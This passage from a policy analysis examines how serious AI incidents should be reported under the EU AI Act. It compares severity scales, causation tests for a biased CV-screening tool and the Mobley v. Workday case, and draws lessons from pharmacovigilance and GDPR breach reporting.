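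The detention does not properly fit any level of the scale. Two days in a cell is more than a limited restriction, but level 2 refers to thousands of people. Someone who applied the definitions literally would choose level 1, "Negligible".

Raters also disagree more when the levels use words instead of numbers. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot-checks that the original version of the tool gave about 20% of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These differences were more common in the qualitative categories, which include discrimination. According to MIT, the current tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

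### Where the methods disagree

| Case | UN principles | DORA's thresholds | MIT's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV tool | Severe because of the number affected, though less grave for each woman | Met: duration and countries | Level 2 or 3 |
| Wrongful detention | Severe: grave and irreversible | Not met without a second criterion, such as media coverage | Level 1, read literally |
| Health data leak | Severe: widespread and irreversible | Probably met: data losses and reputation | Level 3 |

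The methods disagree mainly over the detention. There is a strong case for ranking it first under the UN principles, but it ranks last under the other two methods. Under the UN principles, gravity alone is enough to make a violation severe. DORA has no measure of gravity for the person affected, and MIT's scale defines a serious rights violation partly by the large number of people affected. MIT's scale treats physical harm differently. Level 2 excludes deaths, so a single death has to be at level 3, while the rights column has no clear place above level 1 for a wrong done to one person.

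Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same in different categories, but it is hard to use the scale in practice without assuming so. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible, which requires comparing levels across categories. A law that made every level 3 incident reportable would also compare them, treating the leak as equal to a death. Gomez and colleagues call this "implicit commensuration" and acknowledge that it favours harms that are easy to count.

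### Whether rights violations add up

Measuring severity by the number of people affected also faces a moral objection. A right belongs to a person, and each of the 600 women can complain only about her own lost chance. If totals decide severity, enough trivial breaches, such as misdirected emails, will always outrank one grave breach, such as a man held in a cell. Rights are supposed to rule out that trade, because they protect each person even when ignoring that person's rights would benefit many others. On this view, regulators should judge severity by how badly a violation affected someone and disregard how many others it affected.

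The objection goes too far if it means regulators have no reason to care more about a leak of ten million records than a leak of ten. It also fits discrimination badly, because one woman's rejection may not look wrong until it is seen as part of a pattern. The UN guide lists systematic discrimination among gross human rights abuses, alongside torture and slavery, and adds that other violations can qualify if they are grave and systematic, for example because they take place on a large scale.

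A defender of numerical thresholds can also reply that a reporting threshold allocates regulators' limited attention and doesn't rank wrongs. The man can still complain or sue if the provider doesn't report his arrest. The number of people affected matters to a regulator because correcting the CV tool once would protect applicants at forty employers. The United Nations guide makes a similar distinction. It states that international human rights law has no hierarchy, and it uses severity only to decide which problems a company should address first.

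This reply justifies treating a large number of victims as one ground for reporting, but it doesn't justify requiring a large number in every case, as the Commission's draft does for the rights clause. A company that follows the UN guide must still deal with its less severe problems later, whereas a regulator may never learn of an incident that nobody had to report. The number of people harmed so far can also be a poor guide to which incidents need attention. If dozens of police forces use the same face recognition system, one false match may deserve more attention than a leak that the insurer has already closed, because the error could happen again elsewhere.

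### Moderate harms in several categories

Severity scales usually grade each kind of harm separately, so they can miss an incident that does moderate harm in several ways. Gomez and colleagues tested a five-level framework on ten AI incidents and set its severity threshold at level 4 in any category. In one incident, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Another concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

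Under the scale's definitions, both incidents reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. The framework had no way to combine the scores. The results still list both incidents as escalated after the assessors grouped the individual events together. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, unless the assessors used their own judgement where the definitions were inadequate.

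If only the highest level counts, an incident at level 3 in one category scores the same as an incident at level 3 in five. Suppose criminals used the insurer's leaked data for fraud, employers refused to hire some customers because of their diagnoses, and many others suffered months of anxiety. The leak could stay at level 3, even if the same people suffered all of these harms. Incidents that cause several kinds of harm seem to be getting more common. MIT found that the number of reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories had risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting, since the database depends on voluntary submissions.

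Adding the levels would not solve the problem, because they are ranks, not quantities. On MIT's scale, level 3 for financial loss covers $1 million to $100 million, and level 4 covers $100 million to $10 billion, so there is no reason to think two harms at level 3 equal one at level 4. Some categories also overlap. The CV tool's bias is both differential treatment and a violation of civil rights, so a sum would count it twice.

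DORA combines criteria without adding up scores, since an incident usually has to be reported if it meets two thresholds. A rule for AI incidents could likewise require a report for level 4 in one category or level 3 in two. The categories would have to be distinct, and the rule would still miss the wrongful detention unless the rights levels stopped requiring thousands of victims.

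## Causation when no single loss can be traced

Once a provider decides a harm is severe enough to report, it still has to connect the harm to its AI system. Investigators could trace the air embolism to the oxygen tubing because there was one patient and one wrong connection. The CV tool rejected 7,600 women. A fair tool would have rejected most of them too, and the figures don't show which women it would have passed.

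### The test in the draft guidance

Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, an incident or malfunction counts as the cause of a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test.

The cause can be indirect. In each of the Commission's four examples, someone acts on what the system produced. A doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after a system misreads a scan, and another misses a condition because a system rated the patient as low risk. A lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. An employer considers only the candidates that a biased tool has approved. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads these examples as a sign that the Commission wants the reporting duty to apply broadly (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025).

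The draft also covers only intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes incidents due to unexpected use or "unexpected errors" by users. If a recruiter uploaded a batch of CVs to the wrong vacancy, the provider would probably not have to report the rejections that followed.

### When a reviewer approves everything

Suppose a recruiter at each of the forty employers must confirm the tool's rejections and does so in batches without opening a CV. Formally, a person rejected each of the women. The provider could point to instructions that require an independent review and blame the result on user error.

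That argument depends on the error being unexpected. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A provider can hardly call an error unexpected if the law requires it to prepare for that error. Even if skipping the review counts as misuse, it is foreseeable misuse, which the draft guidance covers.

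A passive reviewer also makes the tool's causal role larger. If recruiters read the rejected CVs and reinstated half of the 600 women whom the bias had excluded, 300 would lose a place because of the tool. If they reinstated nobody, all 600 would. Exempting cases with careless reviewers would therefore remove the reporting duty where the tool had the most influence.

Causation is harder to judge when a recruiter reads each CV properly but can see the tool's low score. The score may have changed the decision, or the recruiter may have rejected the applicant anyway. Records of how often recruiters overrule the tool would help, although a low rate could also mean the tool is usually right.

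The wrongful arrest raises a similar problem. If the vendor's manual tells police to treat a face match only as a lead, an officer who arrests someone on the match alone has misused the system. The vendor might not have expected this misuse the first time, but it should expect it after several such arrests. It may never hear of them, though, because the Commission's large-scale test excludes single arrests.

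### The chance that bias cost one woman her place

If the tool had rejected women at the same rate as men, it would have rejected 7,000 women instead of 7,600, so about 600 women lost a place because of the bias. The chance that a randomly chosen rejected woman is one of those 600 is 600/7,600, or 7.9%, so none of the 7,600 could show from these figures alone that she probably lost her place because of the bias. Yet some of them almost certainly did, because a gap of six percentage points among 20,000 equally qualified applicants is far too large to be due to chance.

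The same calculation works for any harm that also has other causes. Call the rate of harm with the suspected cause *r₁* and the rate without it *r₀*. The share of cases due to that cause is the excess divided by the total:

(*r₁* − *r₀*) / *r₁* = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk, *r₁*/*r₀*. For the CV tool it is 0.76/0.70, or about 1.086, which again gives 7.9%.

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness is above one half only if the relative risk is above 2. American courts have used this as a rule of thumb in toxic-substance cases, where claimants usually have to show that exposure more probably than not caused their illness. Suppose 10 people in every 10,000 develop a disease anyway, and a chemical raises the number to 15. The chemical caused a third of the cases, but all 15 patients would lose in court because nobody can tell which cases it caused. If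 it raised the number to 25, it would have caused 60% of the cases, and all 25 patients could win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill without it. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this "doubling of risk" rule to claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, and the claimants lost.

The doubling rule gives an absurd result in hiring. If a fair tool would reject 70% of women, the relative risk can't exceed 1.43, even for a tool that rejects every woman. If such a tool rejected all 10,000 women, it would have caused only 3,000 of the rejections, or 30%. It would not be reportable under the doubling rule, although the Commission's draft lists such a system as reportable.

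The 7.9% figure also rests on assumptions, including that a fair tool would have passed women at the men's rate. If the employers had room for no more than the 5,400 candidates who passed, a fair tool would have passed 27% of each sex. Then 300 women would have lost a place because of bias, and the chance that any given rejected woman was one of them would fall to 3.9%.

The formula also assumes that the bias never helped a woman. If a fair tool would have rejected some of the women who passed, then more than 600 women lost out, because 600 is only the net loss. But a fair tool passing 30% would have passed only 3,000 women. Even if the biased tool had rejected all of them, the chance that a rejected woman would have passed a fair tool would be 3,000/7,600, or 39.5%, which is still below one half.

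Finally, 7.9% is an average. The chance is higher for a woman who just missed the pass mark than for one who scored far below it. Individual losses are easier to trace with software than with chemicals, because a provider can run the same CVs through a corrected copy of the tool. If the bias took a few points off women's scores, the provider could list the women who would otherwise have passed. But it would need the original applications, and it would have to decide what a corrected tool looks like, since two fair tools might pass different women.

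### How the law deals with untraceable losses

Under EU discrimination law, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The two equality directives of 2000 and the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work divide the burden of proof this way. A gap in pass rates can support the presumption, and the employer can answer it by justifying its selection criteria. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

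A claimant doesn't need to show that she would have got the job. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case, the European Court of Justice allowed a cap on compensation if the employer proves that a better-qualified candidate would have got the job anyway, but the finding of discrimination still stands. The rights clause in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act likewise refers to the infringement of an obligation and doesn't mention a lost job, so the CV tool's provider should not have to identify the 600 women before it reports.

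However, the shifted burden of proof helps only people who already suspect discrimination and bring a claim. In hiring cases, it falls mainly on the employer. Article 73 contains no similar presumption against the provider of the tool.

Some courts instead treat the lost chance itself as the loss. In *Chaplin v Hicks*, an English case from 1911, 50 finalists competed for 12 theatre engagements, and one heard about her interview too late. She could not prove that she would have won, but the Court of Appeal let her keep £100 for the lost chance. On this approach, every woman the CV tool scored lost something, because her chance of passing fell from 30% to 24%. Across 10,000 women, that adds up to the same 600 places. Courts don't always accept this reasoning. In *Hotson* (1987), the House of Lords awarded nothing for a hospital's delay that took away a boy's 25% chance of avoiding a permanent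 hip disability.

Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, and according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, suspicion is enough if someone has died. Reporting a rights infringement therefore requires stronger evidence of cause than reporting a death, although the cause of an infringement is often harder to trace.

The draft guidance seems to equate a reasonable likelihood with a probability above one half, though in ordinary English the phrase could mean less than that. The difference matters little if the provider asks whether its tool led to unequal treatment of women, because it almost certainly did. If the provider asks whether a particular woman lost her place because of the tool, the probability is 7.9%, and on the Commission's reading the provider would report nothing.

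### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing how far a vendor's software can count as the cause of its customers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers decide whom to hire.

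In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's central claims against Workday go ahead. They allege disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

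Mobley also had to allege that the tools caused a disparity. The court accepted the number and variety of his rejections, the hours at which some arrived, and his claim that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. These allegations were enough for a complaint but would be weak proof. A rejection emailed at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software made the decision, but not that the software was biased, because an unbiased filter would also send emails at night.

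In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that employers use its features differently and that its AI cannot reject anyone without their participation. The court answered that a system can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. Whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question for the whole group, however much weight each employer gives to the scores. Applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need to show only that they had to compete on an unequal footing and intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got the job. The court could decide liability for the group first and damages for each person later.

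Several rulings in 2026 also went against Workday. In March, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July the judge refused an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June the court rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law depends on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process.

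The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a ruling of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. The company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand, although some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

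*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at almost 500 that had not.

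That last argument is a but-for argument, since it implies that applicants would have fared the same without the features. It would be strong if it rested on a comparison of rejection rates for large numbers of similar applicants, but individual accounts are much weaker evidence. If a fair tool rejects 70% of applicants and a biased one rejects 76%, someone who applies to many employers of both kinds will get many rejections from each. A long run of rejections therefore also does little to show that Workday's tools are biased. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and it has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

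### Whether a report should need proof of cause

There are good reasons to require some evidence of cause. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it needs to know what it must report. If every bad outcome counted, the CV tool's provider would have to report all 14,600 rejections, including men's, and the authorities would learn nothing from them. A report can also damage the employers it names, even if they did nothing wrong.

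Requiring proof of causation would be too much, though, because under Article 73 the provider investigates after it reports. After almost four years of litigation, nobody has established whether Workday's tools caused a disparity, and a provider under the AI Act would have at most 15 days to report. If the duty to report began only once the provider knew the cause, the provider would also have a reason not to look for it. Maatman and colleagues already advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. Their advice concerns lawsuits, but a strict causal test for reporting would reward the same caution.

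Courts need to know who lost what because they have to decide whom to compensate. A regulator mainly needs to know whether changing the tool would reduce the harm, which evidence about the group can show. The consequences of error also differ, since an unnecessary report leads to an inquiry that finds nothing, while a missing one may leave a biased tool in use at forty employers.

A workable rule could require a report when the tool was used in the decisions and outcomes differ between groups without explanation. The provider can often check the first condition quickly. Workday, for example, told the court that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features. Investigators could work out the cause after the report is filed, as they do with suspected reactions to medicines.

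This rule would produce false alarms, because a gap can also come from differences in qualifications or from an employer's own criteria. The provider should be able to give these explanations in its report without admitting that anyone broke the law. But it would have to report even if a recruiter had confirmed every rejection, because the tool would still have contributed to the decisions.

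## Reporting on suspicion: how medicines safety works

Medicines regulators have long collected reports before anyone has established a cause. Clinical trials can miss rare or delayed side effects, and they usually leave out patients with several illnesses, so some reactions are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding, assessing and preventing these reactions. It often begins when a doctor or patient reports that a medicine may have caused harm. Specialists judge the cause later, when they can compare that report with others.

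### What a valid report contains

The European Medicines Agency's edition of an international standard, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it, so a broken leg the day after a dose of antibiotics counts. An adverse drug reaction is an event for which a causal link with the medicine is at least "a reasonable possibility".

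When a doctor or patient reports an event to the manufacturer unprompted, the guideline presumes that they suspect the medicine, even if they say nothing about the cause. The presumption doesn't cover events from the company's own studies or patient programmes. The company should report those only if it or the person who told it considers a link to the medicine reasonably possible. This is still a lower threshold than the AI Act's "reasonable likelihood", which the European Commission seems to read as more likely than not.

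A valid report needs only four elements:

- an adverse event or reaction;
- a suspected medicine;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

"Identifiable" means that a specific person exists, and the patient's sex or approximate age is enough to show it. The reporter can be a relative or a lawyer and can ask to stay anonymous. The reporting period starts on the day anyone working for the manufacturer, including a contractor, has enough information to see that the report meets all four criteria. Nobody has to decide first whether the medicine was faulty or someone broke the law.

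The length of the deadline depends on how serious the reaction is. The guideline counts a reaction as serious if it:

- results in death;
- puts the patient's life at risk at the time;
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
- causes persistent or significant disability;
- causes a birth defect; or
- is another important medical event, such as a severe asthma-like allergic attack that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room but not admission.

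The last category leaves room for medical judgement, so the list doesn't have to anticipate everything. It also contains no minimum number of patients.

The EU's medicines directive (2001) gives manufacturers 15 days to report serious suspected reactions to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, and 90 days to report non-serious ones that occur in the EU. National authorities have the same deadlines for reports they receive directly from patients and health professionals. The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026), but EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

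Besides reporting individual cases, manufacturers must periodically reassess the medicine as a whole. In periodic safety update reports, they weigh its risks against its benefits and include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it. The marketing authorisation sets the interval. For older medicines without a set interval, the default is every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Makers of generic copies are mostly exempt unless a regulator asks for a report.

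### Judging the cause afterwards

After receiving a report, an assessor can grade how likely it is that the medicine caused the reaction. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) describes the two most common methods. The first comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). Assessors ask whether the timing fits, whether a disease or another drug could explain the event, whether the patient improved after stopping the medicine, and whether the problem returned when the patient took it again. They choose one of four grades, "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". Two more categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

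The second method, the Naranjo scale, assigns points to similar considerations through ten questions. Suppose a patient's liver fails two weeks after she starts a new drug. The failure came after the drug (2 points), she improved when she stopped taking it (1), doctors found no other cause (2), and blood tests confirmed the damage (1). If the other six questions score 0, the total is 6, which makes the drug a "probable" cause. If she also had viral hepatitis, the question about other causes would score −1 instead of 2, and the total would fall to 3, or "possible". Either way, the manufacturer would have had to report the case within 15 days.

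These grades are expert opinions, and experts differ. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had pairs of specialists grade 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. The two specialists agreed exactly in 34 cases using the WHO-UMC categories and in 22 using a more rigid flowchart. Eight of the 96 WHO-UMC grades were "certain", the highest grade, although the specialists had details from the patients' hospital records. A duty to report only cases graded "certain" would have left nearly all of that sample unreported.

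### Finding a signal

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new causal link and warrants investigation. A common way to find one is to check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. In an invented example, a database holds 1,000 reports on a new drug and 100,000 on all others.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
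| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports on the new drug and 0.5% of the reports on the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

If the new drug had the same pattern of reports as the others, analysts would expect about five reports of liver failure instead of 20. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. In the example it is above 40, so the drug meets all three criteria.

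Evans and colleagues applied these criteria to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The method is therefore a way to decide what to investigate, and it depends on people whose job is to sort the results.

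The PRR calculation uses only reports, not the number of patients who took the drug, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that patients on the new drug are four times as likely to suffer liver failure. Twenty cases would be one in 500 if 10,000 people took the drug, but one in 500,000 if ten million did.

### What the reports miss

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and compared them with the official reports. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. At 94%, the 20 reports of liver failure would represent more than 300 cases.

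Reporting rates vary widely even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2022 review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

Doctors are busy treating patients and may not recognise a drug reaction. Manjhi and colleagues describe a patient taking three drugs, all known to disturb the heart's rhythm, whose rhythm problem was not recognised as a reaction at first. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong association between under-reporting and what professionals know and think about reporting. By contrast,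 wildlife collisions with aircraft are hard to overlook and need little explanation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft reach the American regulator's reporting systems.

Companies can also distort the record. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a 2015 article, describes documented incidents in which manufacturers disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. It mentions dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug with a known risk of high blood pressure in the lungs.

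Publicity distorts the figures in the other direction. After a news story or a lawyers' advertisement, people report cases they would otherwise have ignored, which specialists call stimulated reporting. Reports that reach a manufacturer through litigation count as spontaneous under the EMA guideline, so they enter the database with the presumption of suspicion. If a lawsuit brought in 30 more reports of liver failure, the PRR in the example would rise from 4 to 9.7, although the drug was no more dangerous. If a news story instead brought in 1,000 reports of headaches, the PRR for liver failure would fall to 2.

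Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. The rise was therefore not just a result of people taking more medicines, but the comparison can't show whether the medicines had become more harmful or people had become more willing to report.

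### The withdrawal of rofecoxib

Reports are least useful when a drug causes more of something that is already common. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older people with arthritis. Heart attacks are common at that age anyway, so a doctor treating one had little reason to blame a painkiller.

A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, rofecoxib's maker, argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The company withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 after another trial, in which 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. The researchers put the relative risk at 1.92 after adjusting for how long they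 had followed each group.

Manjhi and colleagues present the withdrawal as an achievement of pharmacovigilance. That is fair if pharmacovigilance includes trials on medicines already on sale, but the decisive evidence did not come from individual reports. Nobody could have identified which of the 46 patients the drug had harmed, and the relative risk was just under the doubling that American courts look for. A doctor is much more likely to suspect a drug when a patient's skin starts to detach soon after the first dose, because few other things cause that.

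### Applying the method to rights violations

The wrongful detention would fit the medical form well. The man knows that police arrested him, and if he or his lawyer learns that the police used face recognition, either could supply all four elements of a report. A list of serious outcomes for rights could include detention, just as the medical list includes hospital admission, and harm to one person would be enough for a report. Reporting on suspicion would therefore cover a case that the Commission's large-scale test excludes.

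The CV tool is more like rofecoxib. Each of its 14,600 rejections is an adverse event in the medical sense, an unwelcome outcome for someone exposed to the product. A patient with a rash can see it and usually knows which pills she took, but a rejected woman can't see the bias and may not know that software scored her. Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide. Applicants will then be able to name the product in a report, but the notice won't give them a reason to suspect bias.

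The usual statistics would not reveal the problem even if every rejected applicant filed a report. Women would file 7,600 of the 14,600 reports, or 52%, compared with 50% for a fair tool with the same mix of applicants. The ratio between those shares is 1.04, far below the cut-off of 2. Disproportionality analysis, the family of methods that includes the PRR, works best for outcomes that are otherwise rare, and most job applicants get rejected.

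Someone who combined the forty employers' figures would see the gap at once, but couldn't file it as a case report. Under the EMA guideline, a statement such as "Twenty patients experienced…" is not a case until there is enough information to identify specific patients. Separately, the guideline says manufacturers should tell regulators as soon as possible about important safety findings that don't qualify as case reports, such as a population study that suggests increased mortality. A gap between pass rates of 24% and 30% resembles that kind of finding. A rights law that copied only the case report would leave out this second route, which is better suited to reporting discrimination.

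Analysts would also need a common vocabulary. They can count reports of liver failure from many countries because companies and regulators code reactions with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). No equivalent exists for rights violations. One applicant might describe a rejection as ageism, another might call it unfair, and a third might mention only that it arrived at two in the morning. If each complaint gets a different code, analysts won't see a pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names pharmacovigilance among its models and concludes that AI lacks the institutions for consistent reporting and the analytical frameworks to interpret the reports.

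MedDRA contains terms for symptoms and test results as well as diagnoses, so someone can report yellow skin without knowing what caused it. A vocabulary for rights could start by including similar terms for things people can observe, such as a rejection within an hour, a refusal without reasons or a match to the wrong person. Reporters would need no legal training, because lawyers could decide later whether any of these amounted to discrimination.

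A substitute for the prescribing doctor is harder to find. A doctor can compare a patient's condition before and after treatment, and with that of other patients. EU countries may impose reporting duties on doctors and pharmacists, and every manufacturer must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. The closest equivalent in hiring is the recruiter, who seldom hears from rejected applicants again and works for the company that may be liable. Trade unions and equality bodies see many cases and have better reasons to report, but they mostly hear from people who already suspect something. Even with doctors involved, most drug reactions go unreported, so a rights system that relied on individual complaints would probably miss a larger share of violations.

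Hospitals are an exception, because clinicians are present when the AI is used. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures at meetings modelled on the ones where doctors discuss deaths and complications. Eligible cases include near misses, biased outputs and events in which the AI's contribution is "uncertain but plausible", a standard close to the one used for suspected drug reactions. Privacy incidents are not the main focus, though the meetings could consider those that affect clinical work.

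An AI law should probably not copy the priority that the international guideline gives to unexpected serious reactions, meaning those the product's labelling doesn't mention. This priority makes sense for medicines, because a patient may accept a known side effect for the sake of the treatment. Even for medicines, the EU directive requires reports of all serious reactions. If an AI law exempted expected harms, the supplier of the CV tool could mention in its manual that the tool passes fewer women and then stop reporting it. The rejected women get no compensating benefit from the tool, and a warning to employers doesn't make discrimination lawful.

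### Proposals to copy the system for AI

American proposals for AI adverse event reporting go back at least to 2023, when the National AI Advisory Committee recommended it to the US government, according to Wei and Heim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends such a system and acknowledges that "adverse event reporting" is often used to mean medical monitoring. Developers and downstream users would report incidents after an AI system's release, which would reduce the gap between what companies and governments know. The report calls this a critical first step towards using data to assess the costs and benefits of regulation.

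In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for general-purpose models. Many of the risks depend on where and how people use a model, so testing before release can't find them all. They argue that a reporting system will work only if it gives companies and users a reason to take part, can handle a growing number of reports and connects with existing government systems. FAS, an American science policy organisation, instead proposes a voluntary national hub for reports of system failures, accidents and security breaches, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

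These designs rely mainly on reports from developers and users, and the user of the CV tool is the employer, not the rejected applicant. If only users were invited to report, reports would come only from the party least likely to complain. Wei and Heim point to MedWatch, the American system for medicines, as a model with one central system and different reporting formats for different groups. An AI version could have one form for employers, another for applicants and a third for unions or lawyers who have seen several similar cases.

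*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) comes closer to this idea. It proposes collecting individuals' reports about an AI system and combining them to evaluate it, an approach inspired by the US reporting system for vaccines. This could reveal problems that people recognise but no single complaint would prove, such as a chatbot that repeatedly gives disabled users worse advice. It is less likely to reveal a six-point gap in pass rates, which no applicant can see.

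The missing denominator, the number of people exposed, may be easier to find for AI than for medicines. A drug company has to estimate exposure from sales and prescriptions. The supplier of the CV tool could count every applicant the tool scored, although it could compare men with women only if someone had recorded each applicant's sex. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes classifying types of AI harm by phase, from rare, through rapidly expanding, to endemic and uncontrolled. Regulators could tighten supervision when a harm moved to a worse phase. Better exposure data would make the classification more accurate.

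## Reporting on risk to rights: how data protection works

Organisations in the EU must report many losses of control over personal data whether or not harm follows, so data protection authorities often hear about a problem before anyone has suffered from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, ties this duty to the risk to people's "rights and freedoms". This is probably the closest thing the EU has to a working reporting system for rights, and authorities receive hundreds of reports a day. But the duty applies only when security has failed, so it doesn't cover an organisation's deliberate misuse of personal data.

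### What an organisation must do after a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Examples include the theft of an office laptop containing personal data and an email that sends such data to the wrong person. A software bug can also cause a breach without an attacker. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI estimated that it might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

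After a breach, the organisation's duties under Articles 33 and 34 depend on the risk to the people whose data it held.

| Risk to rights and freedoms | Record the breach | Notify the authority | Tell the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Likely, but not high | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours if feasible | No |
| High | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours if feasible | Yes, without undue delay |

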